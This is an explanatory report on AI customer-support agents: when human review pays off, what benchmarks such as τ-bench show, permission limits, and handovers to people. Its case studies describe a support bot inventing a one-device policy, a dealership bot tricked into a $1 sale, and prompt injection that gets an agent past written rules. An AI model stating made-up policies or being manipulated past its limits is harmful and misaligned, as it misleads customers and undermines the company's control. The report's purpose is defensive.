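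A disputed charge needs evidence from both the customer and the merchant. Suppose human review takes 12 minutes, costs $6, and catches 60% of errors. It saves money when a mistake would cost more than $100, so it is clearly worthwhile when a mistake would cost $400. The company can also split the request. The AI can freeze the card at once, because that is urgent and easy to undo, and leave the decision about the money to a person.

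Bereavement cases also contain some routine work. The agent can use staff-approved text to list the documents the company needs, and it can pass on what the family has already said so that they don't have to repeat it. But when a widow asks whether the company will waive $600 her husband owed, the policy may not give an answer, and she should reach an employee with the authority to decide.

If the agent errs in 0.5% of account ownership changes and reviewers catch half of the errors at $5 a review, review pays for itself when an error costs more than $2,000. Many business accounts are worth more than that. The 0.5% is also unreliable because it comes from mostly honest customers. A thief can keep trying until one attempt works, so his success rate will be higher than any past sample suggests.

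### Confidence thresholds

Some requests within a group are harder than others. A company can give each request a confidence score, let the AI agent settle those above a threshold, and send the rest to support workers. A lower threshold automates more requests but lets through more errors.

| Threshold | Cases the AI settles | Errors | Error rate | Error rate among the added cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
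| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | |
| 0.90 | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 35 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 30.0% |

Managers should base the decision on the last column. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the overall error rate from 2.1% to 4.1%, but the AI gets 13.3% of the 150 added cases wrong. If support workers would get 5% of those cases wrong and cost $4 more per case, giving them to the AI makes sense only when a mistake costs less than $48.

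A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases scored 0.9 turn out to be right. A company needs calibration to use the score in the cost rule, where p for each case would be one minus the score. But calibration alone doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is right 92% of the time and reports 0.92 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but a company can't use its score to tell which cases are more likely to be wrong.

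Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, gives GPT-5.5 a calibration score of 0.890 on airline support tasks, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.720 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. A confidence threshold would therefore remove some errors, but many failures would still rank above successes.

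There are good reasons not to rely on a language model's stated confidence. The model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its reply, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often such replies are right. The number can also reflect only what the model has looked at, so a model that never opened the document containing an exception may be very confident in the wrong answer. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) found in *τ-Knowledge* that some models committed too early to a guess about what a customer wanted instead of asking or searching further. A score of 0.9 may also mean something different after the company changes models.

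The action log often provides better signals, such as whether the agent did every required look-up, whether the refund matches the order, or whether two separate runs reach the same decision. In Wu and colleagues' system, the model can propose escalation, but ordinary code decides whether it is appropriate and limits how many times the system may ask for clarification.

Whichever signal a company uses, support workers should re-decide a random sample of cases both above and below the threshold. If they find no errors in 300 such cases, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is under 1%.

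### How τ-bench tests support agents

A company without records of its own may turn to public benchmarks for an estimate of p. One of the most widely used is τ-bench, launched in June 2024 by Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer support. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a pending order. The agent gets a written policy, a set of tools and a database. After the conversation, software gives the agent full credit if the database matches the one correct final state and the agent told the customer any facts the task requires, and no credit otherwise.

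The original τ-bench had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In June 2025, τ²-bench added telecom support problems that the agent can solve only by guiding customers through steps on their own phones. Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026, adding spoken conversations and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents.

Researchers also use these tasks to measure consistency. Shi and colleagues define pass^k as the probability that an agent completes a task in all k independent trials. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent with a 95% success rate on one trial would succeed in all eight trials about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Real tasks differ in difficulty, which raises pass^8 for the same average success rate. If an agent always completes nine tasks in ten and completes the tenth half the time, its average is still 95%, but its pass^8 is about 90%.

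*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 tasks with simulated customers who were anxious, annoyed or otherwise emotional and could break off the conversation. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 78.6% of single trials on average and in all three trials on 66.5% of tasks (pass^3). If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^3 would have been about 49%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

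A customer's risk of a wrong answer is still 5% when pass^8 is 66%, because she has only one conversation. The comparison shows whether sorting requests by type can work. If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request, the company can send those to people and automate the rest. If every kind fails occasionally at random, sorting won't help, and the company needs fixed checks or review.

### Results in 2026

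The best models now complete most of the older tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted three parts of the benchmark for Japan and corrected them. Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of airline tasks, 84.5% of retail tasks and 99.4% of telecom tasks.

Banking is much harder. In Shi and colleagues' tests, published in March, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks on one trial, and none completed more than 13.4% on all four trials (pass^4). Even when the researchers gave the agents the right documents, the best result was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and her past transactions require the agent to cancel it. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the best score at the start of December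 was 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max. That is about double the March figure, though the test set-ups may differ, and the agent still fails nearly half the tasks.

In September, Artificial Analysis also tested models on 657 workflows in simulated business software, including support work. GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of them, which is the relevant figure for an agent working alone. It scored 68.5% with credit for partly finished tasks.

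Voice agents do worse than text agents. *τ-Voice* reports completion rates of 31–51% in clean audio, compared with 85% for a text model. Sierra reports that the best voice agent had reached 67% by April. A company should therefore not use an error rate from its chat channel to decide what an AI agent may settle by phone.

Some of the benchmark failures come from flaws in the benchmark rather than the agent. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't identify the right payment card, so the agent had to guess. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) also notes that small ambiguities in a policy can change whether a run counts as a success. The scoring also favoured weak models by leaving out runs in which the model repeatedly returned nothing. When Yano and colleagues counted those runs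 as failures, one small model's airline score fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

Even on the corrected retail tasks, one strong model, GLM-5.2, failed 63 of 342 trials. An AI judge attributed only 23 of those failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the scoring. By that count, the agent's own error rate was about 7% rather than 18%. If reviews catch 70% of errors and cost $1.50 each, the cost of an error at which review breaks even rises from about $12 to $32.

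### What simulated customers leave out

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate agents' performance. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

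Simulated customers are easier to help than real ones. They tend to give a name, an email address and an order number in one message, whereas a person writes only that she needs help with a return. In the same study, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. People were also more likely to accuse the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators politely tried something else.

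A company can't correct scores from simulated customers by subtracting a fixed amount, because those scores can be too low or too high. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent that always failed the hardest tasks with simulated customers completed 30.8% of them with people in the United States. On a group of moderately hard tasks, it completed 60% with simulated customers and 39.0% with people. Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. In Singh and colleagues' tests, switching that model lowered GLM-5.3's pass^3 from 66.5% to 31.7%.

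The people in these studies were also role-playing from instructions, with none of their own money at stake, and neither study was designed to test fraud. The results are therefore more useful for delivery queries and small refunds than for disputed charges or changes of ownership.

Customers' ratings alone can't establish whether the agent succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' study, customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures to be successful. They also judged 33% of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The software's scoring is sometimes too strict, but customers are also sometimes happy with a wrong answer.

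### Comparing the agent with support workers

These benchmark results don't include an error rate for trained support workers either. Singh and colleagues had a person attempt selected tasks that every model had failed in all trials, and the person completed them. This shows that the tasks were possible, but not how often a busy support team would get them right. Wu and colleagues compared their system with older software.

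A company can measure the difference by giving the same closed cases to the AI and to support workers who can't see its answers, then having an experienced colleague settle the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. The result can change the decision. In the threshold example, support workers were assumed to get 5% of the 150 harder cases wrong, so the AI should take those cases only if a mistake costs less than $48. If workers get 10% wrong, the limit rises to $120. If they get 15% wrong, the AI is both cheaper and more accurate.

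The comparison should also record which mistakes support workers and the AI agent make. Workers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while an agent that misreads a rule may misread it every time it applies. Ten different errors and one error made ten times give the same error rate, but the company can often fix the repeated error with one correction.

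## Limiting what a support system can promise or change

A company that lets an AI agent settle a request alone still has to decide what the agent can say and do. An agent that answers delivery questions, for example, needs to read orders but not cancel them. Limits like this make the agent's mistakes less harmful, so its work needs less human checking.

### False statements, unauthorised promises and harmful actions

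Suppose a customer wants her money back on a $500 coffee machine. The agent might make a false statement by telling her that the shop accepts returns for 90 days when the limit is 30. It might make an unauthorised promise by offering her a full goodwill refund that only a manager may approve. Or it might take a harmful action by sending $500 to somebody else's card.

Each case causes harm differently. The false statement harms the customer only if she relies on it, for instance by waiting until day 60. The promise forces the shop either to honour an offer it never approved or to break its word. The payment causes harm immediately, whatever anyone believes.

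Fixed checks work best against harmful actions. To pay a refund, the agent has to send the payment system an order number, an amount and a destination, and software can compare all of these with the shop's records. Prior approval is for actions that this comparison can't settle, such as a refund that depends on whether a photo shows damage in transit. Later review is enough by itself only if the company can reverse the action cheaply.

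Promises are harder to control because the agent makes them in ordinary sentences. According to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, someone tricked a Chevrolet dealership's bot into selling a Tahoe SUV for $1. Software can block such a sale, but only after the bot has made the offer. A company can reduce this risk by treating an offer as an action. The agent requests an offer, software decides whether the customer qualifies, and a template puts the amount and expiry date into the message. A filter can hold back any other reply that contains a price or a phrase such as "we will refund". It will miss some promises and stop some harmless replies, so reviewers should still read a sample afterwards. Anything outside the standard offers, such as waiving a debt, needs prior approval.

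No fixed check can establish whether any given sentence is true. Software can insert facts from the company's records, such as a delivery date, and restrict answers on sensitive policies to staff-approved text. For most other statements, the realistic protection is to review them afterward. Prior approval makes sense for a few subjects where a customer could lose a lot by relying on a wrong answer, as the passenger did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. When a reviewer finds a false statement, the company should search its logs for other customers who received it and send them a correction too.

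### Cursor's invented policy

Anysphere makes Cursor, an editor that generates and corrects computer code. In April 2025, Cursor began logging some customers out when they switched between computers. Those who asked support about it got an email from "Sam", an AI support bot, saying this was expected. The bot described one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such rule.

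Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, corrected the answer on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He blamed "a front-line AI support bot". In a second post he said the company used AI-assisted responses as "the first filter for email support" and now labelled them as AI. He also said the developer who raised the problem had received a refund. A software fault that appeared on slow connections seems to have caused the logouts. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, described reports of customers cancelling their subscriptions but gave no number.

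Goldman also reported that there was no human behind Sam's email. A reviewer would probably have stopped it only if they knew Cursor's login rules. The invented rule was plausible, and the company had just changed how it secured login sessions, so a hurried reviewer could have assumed the rule was new. Requiring the bot to cite an approved page for every statement of policy might have worked better. Software can block an answer that cites nothing, although it can't reliably tell whether a real page supports the statement.

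The false answer also hid a fault in the product by presenting it as policy. Support emails are one of the ways a company learns that its product is broken. Someone reading a daily sample of conversations would have had a good chance of noticing that several customers suddenly had the same complaint. The new labels give customers a reason to doubt an answer, but they don't make it more accurate.

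### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit in software

Companies often put limits in the agent's written instructions, such as never refunding more than $50. A language model receives those instructions and the customer's messages as one long text and generates its reply from all of it. Training teaches the model to favour the company's instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A customer can word a message so that the model treats it as a new instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Models also break rules when nobody is attacking them. In Deng and colleagues' tests, for example, they skipped required look-ups.

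A software limit is enforced outside that text. The agent can request a refund but not issue one. The payment system looks up the order, compares the amount with the limit and rejects anything above it, however persuasive the conversation was.

The difference matters most when someone keeps trying. If an instruction holds in 99% of attempts to talk the agent out of it, and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A working $50 limit in the payment system blocks larger amounts no matter how many times the person tries.

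Fixed checks fail too. If the agent fills in a field marked "identity verified", a customer can pass the check by fooling the agent. The software has to take the customer's identity from the login and their address from the account record. A check also has to cover every route the agent can use. If the shop's website enforces the refund limit but the agent connects to the payment system directly, the limit doesn't apply to the agent. And because fixed checks don't account for circumstances, they will refuse some customers who have a good case, and those customers need a person who can help.

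Instructions are still useful alongside these limits. An agent that doesn't know about the $50 ceiling may promise a customer $80, and the shop will break that promise when the software blocks the payment.

### Meta's account recovery failure

In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admitted that its support "hasn't always met expectations". It also reported that, with the help of AI, its success rate in recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms. In March 2026 it launched an AI support assistant that could answer questions and reset passwords, typically in under five seconds. Meta (2026) said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It didn't include account recovery among these examples, although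 giving an account to the wrong person can do as much harm as disabling it.

On 31 May Meta discovered that outsiders were using its AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram to reset other people's passwords. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April, about six weeks earlier, and lists 20,225 people as affected. That total is an upper limit because, as SecurityWeek explains, the rightful owners may have made some of the resets. It covers only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, in addition to the password.

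Press reports named the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora among the victims. Meta confirmed that hackers had taken the White House account but disputed that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to a bug in "a separate code path". People who had lost access to an account could ask the tool for a password reset link by email. Because of the bug, the system didn't check that the email address belonged to the account, and it sent links to people who didn't own the accounts. Meta wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

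Meta's explanation is plausible, but it excuses the company less than it seems to, because Meta built the whole system and account owners had no reason to care which part lacked the check. If Meta is right, nobody had to trick the language model, and an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have failed in the same way. The experts in the Reuters report said instead that hackers persuaded the chatbot. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift said the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls", a criticism that applies whichever explanation is right. Meta's version comes from its own legal department, so an independent investigation might divide the blame between the model and the code differently.

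Meta turned the tool off the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links, and made affected users pass a security check and reset their passwords. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, Meta said it had fixed the bug and warned that the intruders might have seen direct messages and, in some cases, reached linked Facebook or Threads accounts. Meta could return an account to its owner but couldn't reverse any such exposure of private information.

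### What human supervision could have changed at Meta

A working fixed check would have prevented the harm, because the system had both addresses and comparing them takes no judgement. Two-factor authentication didn't depend on the faulty code, and it protected the accounts that used it.

Having a person approve each request first would have been a poor substitute. The takeovers averaged about 460 a day over six weeks, mixed in with an unknown number of genuine requests. Reviewers would have had to notice each time that two addresses differed. If they had caught 95% of the bad requests, about 1,000 of the 20,225 would still have gone through. If their screen had shown only the result of the faulty check, they would probably have approved nearly all of them. People can also be persuaded. Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scams used to target people and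 now target AI agents as well.

Human judgement is more useful for reviewing customers whom a strict check turns away than for comparing email addresses. Some people who lose an account have also lost the email address behind it, so an address check would refuse the real owners. Meta had already added an optional selfie video as another way to prove identity, and a trained employee could weigh that kind of evidence.

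Monitoring might have shortened the attack, but reading conversations one at a time probably would not have helped, since password reset requests are normal for a recovery tool. The better signal was the number of links sent to addresses new to the account, which should have been zero. An alert on that number would have gone off at the first bad link, but a company that thought to set one up would quite possibly have found the missing check too.

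Learning of a flaw from complaints takes less foresight than predicting it. Quartz (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reported that victims had no way to reach a live person. It also reported that people were discussing the flaw on Telegram, a messaging service, in March, before the start date Meta gave. But Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that reinstating her account took only about five to ten minutes.

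If complaints had led Meta to turn the tool off after a week, about 17,000 of the 20,225 takeovers would have been prevented, assuming they came at an even rate. Most probably came near the end, since Reuters placed the attack on the final weekend. An early shutdown would then have prevented more takeovers, but there would also have been fewer early victims to complain. Either way, a support worker whom victims could reach would have shortened the attack only if she could report the pattern to someone able to stop the tool, because restoring accounts one at a time would have left the fault in place.

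### Permissions for a retailer's AI agent

The table lists the permissions for an AI agent at a fictional online shop. The amounts and waiting periods are assumptions that a real shop should adjust based on its own losses.

| Action | Access allowed | Fixed check | Human role | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Read only | Signed-in customer's orders only; card numbers hidden | Later review if look-ups rise sharply | None, because nobody can recall disclosed data |
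| Resend a receipt | Can send it, but not choose the address | Only to the address on the original order; three a day | None routinely | None, but seldom needed |
| Refund $20 | Can pay | Eligible order, not yet refunded; original payment method; $50 per customer a month; daily total for the shop | Later review of a sample; decides whether to raise the daily total | Cancel before payment completes; afterwards, usually accept the loss |
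| Refund $500 | Can prepare, but not pay | No payment without a named employee's approval; any change cancels the approval | Prior approval | Cancel during a 24-hour hold; difficult afterwards |
| Change a login email | Can start the process | Confirmation from the old address and a second proof of identity; alert to the old address; saved cards blocked for 72 hours | Verifies customers who can't confirm | Old address can undo the change for 30 days |
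| Close an account | Can file a request | Fresh login; no open orders or refunds; 30-day wait before deletion | Decides cases with an open order, balance or dispute | Reopen within 30 days; impossible after deletion |

Only the $500 refund needs human review every time. Using the earlier cost-rule figures, a $1.50 review prevents an average loss of $7 on a $500 refund but only $0.28 on a $20 refund.

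The limits on small refunds have to cover totals as well as single payments, because 25 refunds of $20 also come to $500. The monthly limit stops one customer from collecting them all, and the daily limit restricts how much someone with many accounts can collect. If the shop normally pays $1,200 a day in small refunds, it might set the daily limit at $2,000. A weakness found at midnight could then cost the shop at most $2,000 before an employee looks at it in the morning. On a busy day, however, the daily limit will make some honest customers wait.

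Permission to read an order is one of the hardest to reverse, although it looks like the safest. In the earlier simulation where a customer switched identity, the check in the table would have returned nothing for the second name, regardless of how the agent had identified the customer.

Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If receipts went to the account's current address, someone who had just changed the login email could use them to collect the previous owner's details. Receipts therefore go to the address on the original order. The 72-hour block on saved cards serves a similar purpose, because restoring the old login doesn't bring back goods a thief has already ordered.

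The agent's words also have to match what the software did. It should tell a customer that her refund is on its way only after the payment system confirms the refund. Otherwise, if the system correctly blocks the payment, the agent will have told her something false, and she may not find out until her next bank statement.

The shop should test each check without the model by sending forbidden requests straight to the payment or account system, such as a $501 refund under a $500 approval, a request involving another customer's order, or a receipt sent to an unknown address. Testing only through conversation can overlook a missing check, because a well-behaved model may never send the request that would expose it. The shop should repeat these tests on every route to the same action and after every change to the agent or the software behind it. The system should block an action whenever one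 of its checks isn't working.

Limits can also be too tight. The shop should record how often employees allow something that a check blocked. If they examine those cases properly and allow nearly all of them, the check is mostly delaying honest customers, and the shop can probably loosen it.

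## Handing a conversation from AI to a person

When a fixed check rejects an honest customer, she gets help only if a person takes over her case. A company has to decide what triggers that handoff, how early it should happen, and what information the support worker gets before replying.

A company also has to decide what counts as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs that check an agent's replies, counts a transfer to a live person, a ticket that a specialist will handle, and a message that someone will contact the customer. It doesn't count a phone number or a link to a general support page. That seems right, because the customer would still have to find help and probably explain everything again.

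### What should trigger a handover

The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person. The agent should normally comply the first time, and in some countries the law requires it. If ordinary code makes the final check before a transfer, as in Wu and colleagues' system, a stray word won't end a chat that is going well. But a company could use the same mechanism to make customers ask three times before transferring them.

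Some subjects, such as fraud, are risky enough to go to a person regardless of how the agent rates its own ability. Jennifer White of the research firm JD Power (2026) said that banks' virtual assistants consistently fall short on fraud and complex problems, and that limited escalation options often trap customers in loops. A risk rule works even when the agent fails to detect that it can't handle a request. However, it can miss cases because customers don't always use the expected words. For example, someone who has just been scammed may only ask how to cancel a payment.

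Software can easily detect a missing capability when the agent lacks permission for an action. Detection is harder when the agent has the right tools but may have the wrong answer, because the decision to escalate then depends on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for this decision that matches the earlier one for prior approval if the person never makes a mistake. When an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

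The eight models tested had no common threshold for escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. The tasks included loan approvals and hotel cancellations but no support conversations, and companies now have newer models to choose from. Even so, a company that replaces its model without changing the instructions could easily send its support workers far more transfers, or far fewer.

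Software is better suited to detecting repeated failure, because it can count how often the AI agent has asked the same question or failed to find an order. These counts miss a confident wrong answer on the first attempt, because nothing appears to have failed.

A customer's frustration may reveal a problem that the counters don't. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of detecting frustration in a working chat system. A language model did best, with a 16% relative improvement in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. But any such method works only after the customer becomes annoyed, and it can't help someone who quietly gives up.

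The last trigger is a supervisor's own judgement. A supervisor watching a chat may notice before the customer does that the agent has misunderstood, provided they aren't busy with other chats.

### What the support worker needs to know

In a cold transfer, the customer has to start again with the support worker, while in a warm transfer the worker already has the context. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) notes that customers prefer warm transfers but that chatbots have typically been unable to provide them.

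*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum that an AI agent should pass on: the original request word for word, what it has tried, why it is escalating, the saved state of the task, and a next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. A support worker also needs to know which identity checks the customer has passed and what the AI agent has promised.

Suppose a customer's $500 coffee machine arrives with a cracked tank. The note should record that she wants a refund and not a replacement, that she has signed in and sent a photo, and that the agent has prepared the refund but not paid it. It should also record that the refund limit triggered the handover and that the agent told her to expect an answer today. Without knowing whether the refund has been paid, the worker might refund her twice or tell her that money is on its way when it isn't.

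A summary can also pass on the agent's mistakes. If Cursor's support bot had handed over one of its conversations about logouts, its summary might well have reported that the customer had broken the one-device rule. The worker should therefore see facts from the company's records separately from anything the agent said, with a link to each record. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) judges a handover by how much searching and checking it saves the recipient. It cites research in which junior doctors were more likely to rely on memory when patient information took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result. Support workers with a customer waiting probably take similar shortcuts.

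In Wu and colleagues' system, the worker sees the customer's question, the necessary context, the agent's attempted reply and the evidence behind it. Workers also mark which evidence was right, and the company uses their labels to improve the system. This provides corrections for little extra work, but workers should label the evidence only after the customer has an answer.

A worker who takes over a conversation from an AI may receive the information without absorbing it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three commercial products that preserve the conversation at handover. Microsoft Copilot Studio passes on the history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI summary, and Salesforce Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper found no evidence that any of them tests whether the recipient has understood. A simple test is for the worker to restate the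 problem to the customer in one sentence before acting, so that the customer can correct it.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends telling the customer that a handover is taking place and why. An estimate of the wait would also help, especially if she could get a callback instead of waiting.

### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed evidence on handovers comes from Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. The data cover 647 support workers and 680,676 chats, and include a two-week baseline period.

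Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to carry on without it. The agent handled only a small class of standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats in the study. Workers in the AI group handled every other request themselves while monitoring the agent's chats. Software alerted them when a request went beyond the agent's abilities or a customer seemed frustrated, and they could also step in without an alert. A worker who took over a chat had to finish it.

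| | Chat length | Rating (1–5) | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the AI could take | −16.8% | −0.412 | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Requests only people handled | −1.8% | +0.091 | +0.2 points, not significant |
| All chats | −3.2% | +0.055, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |

The AI made standard chats faster, but customers liked them less. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by day, the change in repeat contacts was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 5.2. When they analysed the data by hour, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. A small increase in unsolved problems therefore seems more likely than none.

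The AI raised ratings by 0.091 in chats that people handled entirely without it. Workers in the AI group switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. This change in attention is small relative to the rating gain, so other causes may have contributed.

The overall rating held up partly because the AI handled so few chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the type of request given to the AI made up more than about 18% of the total. This estimate is rough, because giving workers fewer chats might further improve the rest of their work. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and those who left ratings may differ from those who didn't.

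### Results by type of handover

People took over nearly two-thirds of the AI's chats. To see how well this worked, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled from the start.

| How the AI's chat went | Share | Length, as reported | Length, converted | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert, then handover | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
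| Frustration alert, then handover | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The study reports effects on the logarithm of chat length as if they were percentages. This makes little difference for small effects, but a coefficient of −0.646 means chats were about 48% shorter, not 64.6%. The converted column corrects for this.

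Handovers for technical reasons worked well. They took longer, but customers contacted support again no more often and gave similar ratings. Handovers after a frustration alert went badly on every measure. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings still fell, but by less, and customers may have contacted support again less often.

Customers also gave much lower ratings to chats that the AI finished alone, although they were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the way the AI communicates. Weighting the rating change for each type of chat by that type's share of all chats suggests that chats without a handover account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, and those with a frustration alert for less than a fifth. Better handovers alone would therefore probably leave most of the fall in place, unless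 they also reached unhappy customers who never triggered an alert.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because Alibaba randomly assigned workers, not types of escalation. Wang and colleagues matched chats on features such as the subject, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance, but they could not match on what happened later. They therefore compared customers who became upset and triggered a frustration alert with customers who had only started out in a similar mood. Some of the upset customers would have been just as unhappy with a person, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from the AI and the late handover.

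Workers may also have stepped in when they saw an easy solution, which would make their unprompted takeovers look more effective than they were. The poor ratings for chats without a handover are harder to explain this way, since those chats should have been the ones that went smoothly.

### Why late handovers may go wrong

Wang and colleagues argue that frustration alerts came too late. These alerts tended to occur towards the end of a chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, whereas technical alerts and unprompted takeovers came earlier. They suggest that by the time a frustration alert came, workers saw little chance of recovery and tried less hard. They compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people stop trying when they believe their efforts won't make a difference.

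Workers' behaviour fits this account. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after a frustration alert and 10.0 after a technical alert, and communicated proactively in 44% of chats compared with 58%. They also scored lower for seeking information and offering solutions after frustration alerts. Their empathy scores were about the same, so they seem to have stayed sympathetic while doing less to solve the problem.

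Other explanations are possible. The study also counts a worker's smaller share of the conversation as a sign of low effort, but anyone who takes over late will have a smaller share. Fewer messages might mean that the AI had already collected the facts, or that an angry customer left early. Pay may also have contributed. Taobao's workers earned a quality bonus on chats they handled entirely themselves, but for the types of request assigned to the AI, their pay seems to have depended only on volume. That would give them little financial reason to spend ten minutes helping an angry customer, but it can't by itself explain why they did less after a frustration alert than after a technical one, because the pay was the same for both.

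A company could test the timing by randomly assigning chats to an earlier or a later alert. It could also watch for bad answers from the chatbot instead of waiting for the customer to get angry. In an example from *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction Analysis* (2021), a chatbot gave an irrelevant answer to a customer who had described a skin problem and asked for a recommendation. An existing detection model flagged only the two unhappy messages that followed, while the paper's new model also flagged the bad answer. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it shows how a handover could happen before the customer complains.

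The Alibaba experiment used AI from 2024. A current agent may fail less often and communicate better, so the size of the rating loss may no longer apply. The findings about late takeovers probably depend less on the model, because they concern how people react to a conversation that has already gone wrong.

### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

Alibaba's workers both supervised the AI and handled their own chats. The alternative is a specialised team that only supervises.

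Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But specialists would no longer handle ordinary requests from start to finish, so they might lose touch with customers' problems and the skills needed to solve them. They would also spend their days with people the AI had already annoyed, which could be exhausting. Mixed roles keep those skills in use and seem to improve the chats that people handle alone. But a worker in the middle of her own chat may not notice that the AI's customer is losing patience.

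The experiment included no specialised team, so this half of the comparison is reasoning, not a finding. The authors do not think either arrangement is best in every respect. Specialists make more sense where frustration is common or a late handover is expensive, as with fraud. For standard shopping requests, a company could reasonably start with mixed roles and better alerts, since this keeps the benefit Alibaba measured. Deciding how many people either arrangement needs requires a separate workload calculation.

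### What 90% precision and recall mean

Recall and precision measure how well an AI agent chooses which customers to transfer to a person. Recall is the share of customers it transfers among those who need a person. Precision is the share of its transfers that were necessary.

Suppose 800 of 10,000 customers need a person, and the agent transfers 90% of them. It transfers 720 and misses 80. If those 720 make up 90% of all its transfers, it makes 800 transfers in total, 80 of them unnecessary.

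*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at the British bank NatWest that talks to customers about fraud, scams and disputed transactions and sends them to the right team. A separate component checks whether customers want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability. The bank reports precision and recall above 90% for this component in the main handover scenarios.

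The tests were largely artificial. The bank measured handovers using a set of trigger phrases and reports no results from live customers. For the wider evaluation, it simulated about 3,000 cases in which language models played "digital twins" of customers, based on old phone transcripts. The best model classified cases 30.6% more accurately than the old phone menu in these simulations, but the average gain was 16.0% when the bank's own experts tested the agent. The two tests may have used different versions, but the gap is a reason not to expect live use to match the simulations.

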